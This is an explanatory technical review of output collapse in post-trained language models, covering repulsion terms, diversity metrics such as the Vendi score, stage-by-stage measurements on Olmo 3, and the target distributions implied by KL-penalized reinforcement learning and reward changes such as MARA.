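# Can explicit repulsion terms keep aligned language models from collapsing onto a single answer?

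## Why aligned models repeat themselves, and what a repulsion term is

Output collapse occurs when a language model concentrates its answers to a prompt on one or a few of the acceptable ones. Much of the literature calls it mode collapse. It is clearest after developers train a model to follow instructions and satisfy human raters, and current systems still have it. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using prompts no more specific than "write a story". About half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and about a quarter had a character named Elias.

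One proposed remedy is a repulsion term, a part of an update or objective that pushes similar things apart or penalizes their similarity. Statisticians use such terms to keep a set of points from bunching together when the points have to represent a whole distribution.

### What post-training does to a distribution

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, so the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. A program draws an answer at random from this distribution, one token at a time. Two draws may differ a lot or hardly at all, depending on how spread out the distribution is.

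Training on a large amount of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. All later training is called post-training, and it usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate chosen answers to prompts. Preference learning uses pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on these pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In this literature, an aligned model is one that has gone through some or all of these stages.

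For mathematics or code the score can come from a program that checks the result. For a story there is nothing to check, so developers train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers raters will prefer. It gives each answer y a number r(y), and the predicted chance that raters prefer y to y′ is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then looks for the model π that maximizes

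average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, where reinforcement learning starts. The second part, the KL (Kullback-Leibler) penalty, is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the answers π gives. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as π favours answers that the reference model rarely gave. The number β sets the penalty's weight. The target distribution is the one that would maximize the whole expression if optimization were perfect.

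The reward r(y) depends only on the prompt and the answer y, so a story that the model has already told a thousand times scores as high as it did the first time. The KL penalty discourages the model from concentrating on one answer, but only weakly. Suppose the reference model spreads its probability evenly over ten good answers. A model that gives only one of them incurs a penalty of β ln 10, or about 2.3β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 units of reward, roughly the gap between two answers when raters prefer the better one 56% of the time.

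### The same doctor every time

Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close family member. One answer began "Dr. Amelia watched with a heavy heart" and went on to describe her elderly father. Another began "Dr. Amelia tended to her ailing father". In a third, from the slides for their paper, Dr. Amelia holds her grandmother's hand. Each story is competent, and a user who asked only once would have no reason to complain.

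The prompt allowed other answers. When Slocum and colleagues trained with a changed objective, the answers included a Dr. Alanna with her mother and a Dr. Emma Hughes with her younger sister. Raising the temperature, which flattens the token probabilities during sampling, worked less well. At a temperature of 1.4, one story had a Dr. Amari, but another still had Dr. Amelia, in a passage that broke down into non-words and scraps of code.

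Asking for a random number gives a cleaner comparison of a model before and after preference training. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked several versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 for an integer between 0 and 10, 1,500 times each. The base model's answers were spread fairly evenly, with 7 slightly more common than the rest. The version trained with DPO strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own aligned version gave 7 most of the time. Of the aligned models, the one trained only with supervised fine-tuning came closest to an even spread, but its answers were still much less even than the base model's.

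The base model's slight lead for 7 hints that post-training may enlarge preferences that already exist. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that this is the general pattern. They had a base Llama model complete a metaphor about time, and its answers ranged from a rubber band to a worm. They then fine-tuned it on fewer than a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. Of 100 new metaphors, 48 compared time to a river, and the sandwich comparison did not become common. Even without fine-tuning, the base model compared time to a river in 87% of its answers when they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the prompt.

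### How users noticed it in 2022

Users began to discuss the problem in 2022, when they noticed it in OpenAI's public model text-davinci-002. When they asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model heavily favored 97. Its versions of a comic story about a lawyer hired by a chatbot kept ending with the narrator walking out. The people who collected these examples assumed that OpenAI had trained the model with RLHF and blamed RLHF for the repetition.

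The assumption was wrong. OpenAI had disclosed little about the training, and it later emerged that the company had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, which is imitation. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, reports results for some of the same prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The preference for 97 was gone. Across four random-number prompts, the base model did not consistently spread its probability more widely than the tuned ones. Conjecture's researchers also got the departing narrator from an older model with no such tuning. Their tentative explanation was the KL penalty, which ordinary fine-tuning usually lacks.

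One reader of the post objected that text-davinci-003 wrote far narrower poetry than its predecessor. The reader also argued that the spread of a single next token is the wrong thing to measure, since texts can differ at every word and still converge on the same content. Conjecture tested only a handful of prompts, and added that OpenAI's GPT-4 report, published soon after the post, did show a loss of calibration after RLHF. This exchange is poor evidence for or against any one training method, but the objection about measurement has held up well.

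### Particles, kernels and three points on a line

Statisticians often have to represent a distribution that they cannot write down in full. One way is to use a set of points, called particles, with many where probability is high and few where it is low. If each particle simply moves toward higher probability, it climbs to a nearby peak and stays there, and a hundred particles on the same peak carry no more information than one. A repulsion term prevents this with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two particles are.

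Suppose three points on a line start at −0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, and each is pulled toward the single peak of a distribution at 0 with a force equal to its distance from 0. With no other force, all three slide to 0. Now suppose each point also pushes every other point away with a force of d × e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the two points and e^(−d²/2) is their kernel score. The points spread until push and pull balance, at about −0.93, 0 and 0.93. Their positions now indicate the width of the distribution as well as its peak.

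The kernel determines how strongly two points repel each other at a given distance. At distance 1 the force is 0.61, and at distance 4 it is about 0.001, so distant points hardly interact. Two points in exactly the same place do not repel each other at all, because d is zero. Copies of one model therefore need some initial difference, or this kind of force will never separate them.

The best-known method of this type is Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which combines the pull toward high probability and the push from the kernel in a single update. In high-dimensional spaces, its particles tend to spread too little, which statisticians call variance collapse. This differs from output collapse, but a language model with billions of parameters could show both.

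### Repulsion between what?

A particle can be a whole model, part of a model, or an answer. *Learning Robot Policies from Sparse Success Signals* (2026) treats each complete robot controller as a particle and applies SVGD to the set. *Variational Proximal Policy Optimization* (Dia, 2026) uses a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many interchangeable blocks, called experts. It applies repulsion between the experts. *ProteinZero* (2025) trains a protein-design model with reinforcement learning and adds a penalty on similarity between sampled outputs, alongside a KL penalty.

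Success at one of these levels does not guarantee success at another. For example, Dia measures how similar two experts are by comparing the dominant output direction of their weights. Two experts can differ greatly by this measure while the model keeps naming its doctor Amelia.

Repelling the answers themselves avoids this gap, but the result then depends on the similarity measure, the rule for scoring how alike two answers are. It may be a distance between embeddings (vectors that place texts with similar meanings close together), a trained classifier, or a check of whether two final answers match. Each of these can misjudge some answers. For example, the penalty in *ProteinZero* depends on the average embedding of the outputs, so outputs that fall into two opposite clusters can escape it. Researchers often summarize the similarities within a set of answers as a Vendi score, an effective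 number of distinct answers computed from the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. For sixteen answers, the score ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 16 if they have nothing in common.

So whether repulsion works has no general answer. It depends on what repels what, by which measure, and on what the variety is for.

### What the variety is for

The plainest reason to want varied answers is that some tasks need them. A writer who asks for ten openings wants ten different ones, and a researcher who simulates a population needs respondents who differ. *Generative AI mode collapse* lists such simulations among the uses that collapse harms. Being predictable is also a disadvantage in games. West and Potts had models play rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that knew their move probabilities. In every hundred rounds, the larger base model lost 15 more than it won, and Meta's aligned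 version of the same model lost 50 more than it won.

Variety also helps with hard problems, where a user can generate many answers and keep the best or the most common. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared two versions of Olmo 3 that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on a single try. One version had twice as much variety among its correct answers as the other. Taking the most common of sixteen answers raised its accuracy by 15%, compared with 7% for the other version.

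A separate purpose is to express uncertainty honestly. A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives to claims match how often such claims are true. A model that puts 99% on answers that are right 70% of the time misleads anyone who relies on its probabilities. Slocum and colleagues raise the same concern about opinions. If survey respondents split 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% over how best to reduce income inequality, a model that gives the first option 99% misrepresents the public.

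But varying its answers is only one way for a model to be honest about uncertainty, and often a clumsy one. If a claim is 80% likely to be true, a user is better off reading "probably" every time than "yes" four times out of five and "no" the other time. A repulsion term doesn't depend on which claims are true, so it could increase variety without improving calibration, or even make calibration worse.

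The remaining purpose concerns the overseer, the person or model whose judgments supply the training signal. An overseer who sees two stories about Dr. Amelia and her father can reveal very little about what else the overseer would have liked. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning, has the same limit. It samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so when they all score alike, it has nothing to reinforce. Dia proposes repulsion partly for this reason, to push redundant experts toward "unexplored areas of the preference landscape". This variety matters during training, but the finished model might still properly settle on one answer.

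### When one answer is right

Many prompts, such as sums, have only one correct answer, and much of a base model's variety on them consists of mistakes. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from narrowing among correct ones. Narrowing accounted for less than a tenth of the lost variety on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, but 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions.

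Disagreement among raters can also be noise. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in one dataset they used, and much of that disagreement was probably accidental. When it is, some sharpening toward the majority helps. Ordinary DPO beat their more varied models on easy and medium mathematics problems.

Agreement between samples does not prove that an answer is correct, however. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking the most common answer lowered accuracy for every model. Fine-tuning can also leave models too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) documents models that vary more than the data they should match. The right amount of variety differs from prompt to prompt, and a kernel can't determine that amount because it measures only similarity. On an arithmetic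 question, a repulsion term by itself would favour a wrong answer over a second copy of the right one.

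## Measuring how much variety was lost and at which stage

Before trying to restore variety, a developer has to find out what post-training removed, because some of it may have been mistakes. The developer samples answers from the model's checkpoints, the copies saved after each stage of training, using the same prompts, settings and number of answers per prompt. The developer computes several diversity scores for each checkpoint, then discards the wrong or unacceptable answers and computes the scores again. If the scores still drop from one checkpoint to the next, that stage of training reduced the variety of good answers.

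### Making the checkpoints comparable

Sampling settings affect variety scores, so they have to be the same for every checkpoint being compared. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every checkpoint of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, at a temperature of 0.6. The recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0, so they tested that model at both settings. Its answers were 11% less varied in meaning at 0.6, a small difference compared with the losses they found from training.

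The prompt format is harder to match, because post-trained models are designed to take a chat template and base models are not. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, gave their base model the bare prompt and used the template for later checkpoints. Fortier and colleagues left base models out of their stage-by-stage comparison because the special prompting they need would have confounded it. Adding a few cheerful words before the prompt was enough to make their base model repeat itself. The measured drop in variety from a base model to the first tuned checkpoint can therefore reflect the prompt format as well as the training.

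### Four ways to score a set of answers

Mean pairwise embedding distance measures variety in meaning. It is 1 minus the average cosine between answers' embeddings over all pairs. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so a distance of 0 means the answers are all alike.

Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) measures variety in wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. Longer answers contain more distinct n-grams by chance, so a plain count would reward length. EAD divides the number of distinct n-grams by the number expected from T random draws out of a vocabulary of size V, where T is the total number of n-grams in the answers:

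EAD = distinct n-grams / [V · (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T)]

Karouzos and colleagues average this over n from 1 to 5.

A third score uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair of answers, a classifier estimates the probabilities of implication and contradiction. The pair's similarity is the implication probability minus the contradiction probability, averaged over both directions, and the diversity score is 1 minus the mean similarity. The score is near 0 when the answers imply one another, near 1 when they are logically unrelated, and above 1 when contradictions outweigh implications.

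Friedman and Dieng proposed the fourth score in *The Vendi Score* (2022). It starts from a table of similarities between all K answers, with 1 for identical answers and 0 for unrelated ones. Dividing the table by K gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ are never negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

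Suppose four answers form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs. The table of similarities is

```
1 1 0 0
1 1 0 0
0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1
```

After division by 4, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. The zeros contribute nothing, so the entropy is ln 2 and the Vendi score is 2, as it should be for two distinct answers.

Mean distance gives less detail here than the Vendi score. Four of the six pairs are at distance 1 and two are at distance 0, so the mean is 0.67. Four answers that all differ moderately, with a cosine of 1/3 between every pair, have the same mean distance, but their Vendi score is 3.5 rather than 2.

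With real embeddings, however, the Vendi score can be much lower than the number of different ideas in the answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that answers expressing different ideas in response to the same prompt typically have a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they share a topic, a length and a style. Sixteen answers with a cosine similarity of 0.7 between every pair have a Vendi score of only 3.9, and four such answers score 2.2. Scores from different checkpoints can be meaningfully compared only if they are computed with the same embedding model and the same number of answers.

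Resampling the answers with replacement, the usual way to put an error bar on a score, also misleads here because it creates duplicates, which lower the Vendi score. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a study of website designs, avoids this by drawing subsets without replacement and by using a jackknife, which recomputes the score with one item left out at a time.

Khoriaty and colleagues tested which diversity scores agree with people, using a benchmark for which crowd workers wrote either five different continuations of a text or five paraphrases of one continuation. On its best-known task, completing a prompt, a threshold on embedding distance told the two kinds of set apart 90% of the time, compared with 75% for a count of distinct n-grams and about 50% for guessing. A wording score, such as the n-gram count, is still useful alongside a meaning score, such as embedding distance, because a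 gap between them reveals paraphrase.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues applied all four scores to 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with about 7 billion parameters each. The 15 tasks covered summaries, code, mathematics, factual questions, instructions, stories and contested values. They used 500 prompts for most tasks and sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

The checkpoints belong to three lineages that share one base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in the imitation stage they learned from about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. Instruct models answer directly, and their imitation data came from a wider range of sources. Both kinds of model then went through DPO and a form of GRPO with checkable rewards and no KL penalty. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

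The table shows how much the mean pairwise embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Lineage | Imitation | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

The same sequence of methods reduced variety at different stages in Think and Instruct. Think lost nearly all its variety during imitation, so there was little left for DPO to remove. Instruct lost a large share during DPO, most of all on summaries and on questions about what a piece of code does. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data and advise against imitating only one or two teachers when variety matters.

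The 38% loss in the Instruct row is a net figure. Instruct's imitation stage started from the Think model, which had already been through imitation, so variety first fell by 62% and then partly recovered during training on answers from more sources. This supports the reading above, but the second dataset also differed in other ways, such as leaving out the reasoning, and any further training might have restored some variety to a collapsed model. No experiment varied only the number of teachers.

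RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence for skipping the first two stages, because these models also learned less. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they solved 50% to 61% on the first try, compared with 93% for Think. A judge model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97% for the final Think and Instruct models. Some of the variety survived because the models had changed so little. The Olmo 3 runs also provide little evidence about standard RLHF, because none of them used a KL penalty in reinforcement learning.

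The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the final Think and Instruct models. Stories started highest, at 6.9, and ended at 2.6. On GSM8K, Think's sixteen answers scored 1.3, close to the 1.0 that identical answers would score. The Vendi score and the mean distance use the same embeddings, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

Wording, by contrast, became more varied. On story prompts, Think's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so the final model used a wide vocabulary to tell similar stories. The size of the rise may be misleading, because EAD pools the n-grams of all the answers, and a base model that repeats itself within a single answer would also score low. Even so, a developer who measured only wording would have concluded that post-training made the stories more diverse.

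On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78% of its variety in meaning, but its NLI score stayed slightly above 1, which means its answers still contradicted one another on balance. Instruct's score fell below 1. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether Think was expressing a range of views or being inconsistent.

### Turning off the reasoning

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether Think models give similar answers because writing out a chain of reasoning leads them to the same conclusion each time. They inserted an empty reasoning block, which made the models answer immediately. On GSM8K, accuracy dropped by 18 percentage points, but variety stayed at about 0.05. They conclude that the collapse is in the model's weights, and that switching to direct answers does not recover variety on any task.

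The paper's own results for summaries don't fit the conclusion that the format makes no difference. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarize, the final Think model's embedding distance doubled from 0.16 to 0.32 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.35. It also more than doubled on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The summaries also got worse. On TL;DR, the share that the judge preferred to human-written references fell from 38% to 12%. The extra variety may therefore consist largely of bad summaries, but the conclusion still holds only for most tasks.

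Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning before scoring, so all of these measurements cover only final answers. Two solutions that reach the same answer through different reasoning can look identical.

### Wrong answers removed, right answers narrowed

Karouzos and colleagues computed the embedding distance twice on six tasks with checkable answers, once over all sixteen answers and once over only the correct ones, to separate narrowing from the removal of wrong answers. The share of the loss due to narrowing is the drop among correct answers divided by the drop among all answers. They call the rest of the loss quality control.

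The figures below compare the base model with the final Instruct model on four of the tasks. MBPP, like HumanEval, is a set of programming problems.

| Task | All answers, base → Instruct | Correct answers, base → Instruct | Share that is narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
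| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues quote different shares, putting narrowing at 83% on IFEval and only 38% on MBPP. Their scores for the final Think model imply 95% and 65%, close to the Instruct figures above. Narrowing accounts for a larger share of the loss on IFEval either way, but the final models' scores imply that it accounts for most of the loss on MBPP too. A measure designed for code also suggests narrowing on MBPP. The average distance between the syntax trees of working programs fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for Instruct and 0.59 for Think.

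A repulsion term should aim to restore only the variety lost among correct answers. On HumanEval, the gap in variety between the two checkpoints is 0.03 for correct answers and 0.32 overall, so a term that brought the overall score back to the base model's level would have to do so almost entirely by adding programs that don't work.

On HumanEval, the base model's correct-only score is probably based on easier problems than Instruct's. A prompt counts towards this score only if the model answered it correctly at least twice, and the base model got fewer than a fifth of its attempts right. Restricting the comparison to prompts that both checkpoints solved at least twice would remove this difference.

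An answer counts as correct on IFEval if it obeys the formatting instructions, whatever the quality of its content. Some of the variety lost on IFEval may have been poor writing in the right format, so 91% is better read as an upper limit on the loss worth repairing. Stories have no such check, so a developer would need a judge or a reward threshold to decide which ones to keep.

### Other models, other training data

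The Olmo 3 results cover only one model family at one size, 7 billion parameters, but two other studies also place much of the loss early. Khoriaty and colleagues tested the four stages of the older Olmo 2, also at 7 billion parameters, with a score that uses no embeddings. A separate base model processes the answers in sequence and predicts later ones easily if they repeat earlier ones. The score measures how hard the last answer still is to predict, in bits per byte, multiplied by a factor that penalizes incoherent text. On 150 everyday instructions, the score fell from 0.48 to 0.33 after imitation, to 0.29 after DPO and to 0.28 after reinforcement learning. Imitation accounted for about three quarters of the drop.

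Fortier and colleagues included larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, from the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 families. On 100 open-ended queries, the average cosine similarity between a model's answers was already above 0.7 for most queries after imitation, and DPO and reinforcement learning raised it only modestly. Nearly the same queries had the most uniform answers at each stage. These results are compatible with the 23% that Instruct lost to DPO, because the larger losses in that study came from tasks that Fortier and colleagues did not test. On that study's open-ended tasks, such as stories and everyday requests, DPO removed between 2% and 15%.

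An earlier paper by Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), compares training methods more directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarize Reddit posts and measured the variety of its summaries of news articles. The embedding-based score was 0.46 after imitation alone, 0.35 with GRPO added, 0.24 with DPO and 0.21 with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. So the method can matter a great deal, but when imitation used news summaries, every method ended at 0.30 or 0.31. The stage responsible for the loss in one pipeline may not be responsible in another, so a developer has to measure each pipeline.

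### When post-training seems to add variety

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) reports an apparently opposite result. It measures effective semantic diversity, which counts variety only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. By this measure, every post-training method increased variety relative to the base model, and reinforcement learning increased it more than imitation did.

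The conflict comes mostly from what the measure counts. Suppose that in sixteen attempts, a base model gives three valid answers, all different, and a tuned model gives fifteen valid answers but only five different ones. The tuned model gives more distinct valid answers, although most of its valid answers are duplicates. The study found this pattern in comparing preference-tuned models with models trained only by imitation. The preference-tuned models had more duplicates among their high-quality outputs, but they produced so many more of these outputs that the number of distinct ones was still higher.

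The number of distinct valid answers per attempt is the more useful measure for someone who wants several usable answers, and by that measure post-training may already have helped. The number of duplicates among the valid answers is a better guide to whether there is repetition for a repulsion term to reduce. Reporting only one of these measures can mislead, as can reporting diversity without quality. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) reports a small test in which the base version of Llama 3 8B gave answers about three times as varied as the aligned version's, but they scored only about a sixth as high on quality.

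### Benchmarks and what to compare them with

Many developers release only a finished model, so there is no earlier checkpoint to compare it with. Two benchmarks directly measure how varied such models' answers are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended queries from real conversations with chatbots. They chose 100 of them and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. For the 25 models they report in detail, the average cosine similarity among one model's answers to a query exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

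As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated queries have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any two sensible answers to the same question would be far more alike than that. Of the pairs they identified as expressing different ideas, 20% to 32% also had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated queries suggests. Neither study has human answers to the same queries. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from crowd workers but gave up because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

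Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) compared 20 leading models with human writers in *NoveltyBench* and found that the models produced significantly less variety. Larger models were often less varied than smaller ones of the same family. The benchmark has 100 hand-picked prompts and 1,000 from real users, and a model answers each one ten times at a temperature of 1.0, as *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) describes. A classifier then sorts the ten answers into groups of rough equivalents, and the score is the number of groups. This avoids having to choose a cosine threshold, but the classifier also makes mistakes. Khoriaty and colleagues put its accuracy at 79%.

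Ten or even fifty samples also miss rare answers. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examines about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. The models often repeated common forms and subjects, but in a sample that large, novel poems also appeared without special prompting. An answer with a probability of 1% will be missing from a set of sixteen samples 85% of the time, so a checkpoint that still gives it occasionally will usually get the same score as one that has lost it. The difference matters because a method that reweights sampled answers could revive the answer only in the first checkpoint.

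## Checking whether the training objective asks for a single answer

Measurements can show at which stage the model's answers lost variety, but not whether training failed there or worked as designed. A short calculation of the target distribution, which is what perfect optimization would produce, can often settle this. If the target puts nearly all its probability on one answer, a better optimizer will bring the model closer to always giving that answer.

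In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) made this calculation for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and concluded that common settings produce such targets. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the same optimum for DPO in *Diverse Preference Optimization*. For imitation, the target is instead the distribution of the training examples. A developer who finds that most of the diversity is lost during imitation, as in the Olmo 3 Think models, should look at the examples first.

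### Deriving the target

The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL penalty. Both parts are averages over the model's own answers, so they combine into one:

average of [r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

Now define a new distribution G:

G(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / ζ

The number ζ is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log G(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log ζ. Putting this into the objective turns it into

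β log ζ − β · KL(π ‖ G)

The first term does not depend on the model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals G, so G is the target distribution.

Nobody can compute ζ for a language model, because it sums over every possible text. It cancels, however, when one compares two answers:

log(G(y₁) / G(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β

The target's log odds are therefore the reference model's log odds plus the reward gap divided by β. A developer can look up all these quantities for any two sampled answers.

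### How small differences become large ones

Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely, and the reward for one is 0.1 higher. With a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, the odds in favour of the better answer are exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1. With the values that Slocum and colleagues consider usual, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 (β = 0.01) or 2.7 to 1 (β = 0.1). The odds depend only on the ratio of reward to β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards.

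*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but they can be so small, 10⁻⁴³ for example, that the model still gives a single answer almost every time.

If both answers are correct and earn the same reward, as when a program marks mathematics answers 1 if correct and 0 if not, the reward gap is zero and the target keeps the reference model's odds. For example, if the reference model gives one answer 15 times as often as the other, so does the target, whatever the penalty strength β.

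If the rarer answer also scores higher, β determines which one dominates. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, a familiar answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model. A less familiar one has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The target gives them equal probability when

β = (1.0 − 0.75) / (5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.132

In the simulation, the preference flipped from the familiar answer to the better one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. The formula gives odds of 1.3 to 1 for the familiar answer at 0.15. The odds favor the better answer by 1.8 to 1 at 0.10 and by about 10 billion to 1 at 0.01. Only a narrow range of β keeps both answers in regular use, and a different pair of answers would need a different range.

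### Collapse that the target does not explain

The formula implies that training should leave the relative odds of equally rewarded answers unchanged. GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment suggests that it often does not. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across several random seeds and values of β, all but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single number. Most settled on 1, which the starting model favoured. Those runs became more concentrated than their target, unless the starting model already gave 1 almost every time. Any run that settled on 2 ended up favouring the number that was less likely under the target.

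Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, trace this kind of collapse to the path that training takes. They analyze a simplified model that chooses directly among outcomes, such as final answers, without a KL penalty. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i and aᵢ its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average reward. Then

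rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. The average reward is 0.8, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2. But the push toward each answer is its advantage times its probability, which is 0.12 for the first and only 0.04 for the second. The gap between them therefore widens even though they are equally good.

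Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, which is too strong a claim when answers have tied rewards. Once wrong answers have fallen to 1%, the advantage of a correct answer is only 0.01, and the drift toward a single answer slows sharply. A KL penalty also pulls the odds between tied answers back toward those of the reference model, though a weak penalty may not restore them before training ends. Without a KL penalty, as in the Olmo 3 runs, all mixtures of top-scoring answers are equally good under the objective, so which answers survive depends only on the path of training.

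### Why forward KL is no general cure

Some researchers blame the collapse on the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty is a reverse KL, which averages over the model's own answers. Forward KL averages over the other distribution's answers, so it heavily penalizes a model for leaving any of them out. Fitting a single bell curve to a two-peaked distribution with reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while forward KL stretches it across both.

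GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast arises because a single bell curve cannot have two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks, which makes both divergences zero. Language models are flexible enough that the shape of the target matters more than the direction of the divergence.

Using forward KL as the penalty also changes the target, to

G(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Two tied answers have the same denominator, so the 15 to 1 odds remain. Unequal rewards do less damage than before. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers whose rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001 gives odds of about 200 to 1 instead of 10⁴³ to 1. The second answer would still appear only once in about 200 samples. In the experiment with 1 and 2, ordinary training failed with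 either penalty.

An entropy bonus directly rewards a spread-out distribution, and it does bring the probabilities of tied answers closer together. With the same weight as the KL penalty, it shrinks the odds of 15 to 1 to the square root of 15, about 3.9 to 1. But it also halves the effect of reward differences, so bad answers become more likely too. Soft Preference Learning, which Slocum and colleagues used for their doctor stories, adjusts the objective in this way.

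### Changing the reward so that good answers tie

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a more selective change, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). It needs no measure of how similar two answers are. For each batch of sampled answers, the procedure is:

1. Score the answers and set a threshold τ above which an answer counts as good.
2. Among the good answers, choose the one with the highest probability under the reference model as the anchor, z.
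3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).
4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

With the new reward, π_ref(y) cancels out of the target formula, so every good answer gets the same target probability. In the 15 to 1 example at β = 0.1, the rarer answer gets a bonus of 0.1 × ln 15, or about 0.27, which makes the target an even split. However, an excellent answer no longer has any advantage over one that barely passes the threshold. For open-ended prompts, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's rewards.

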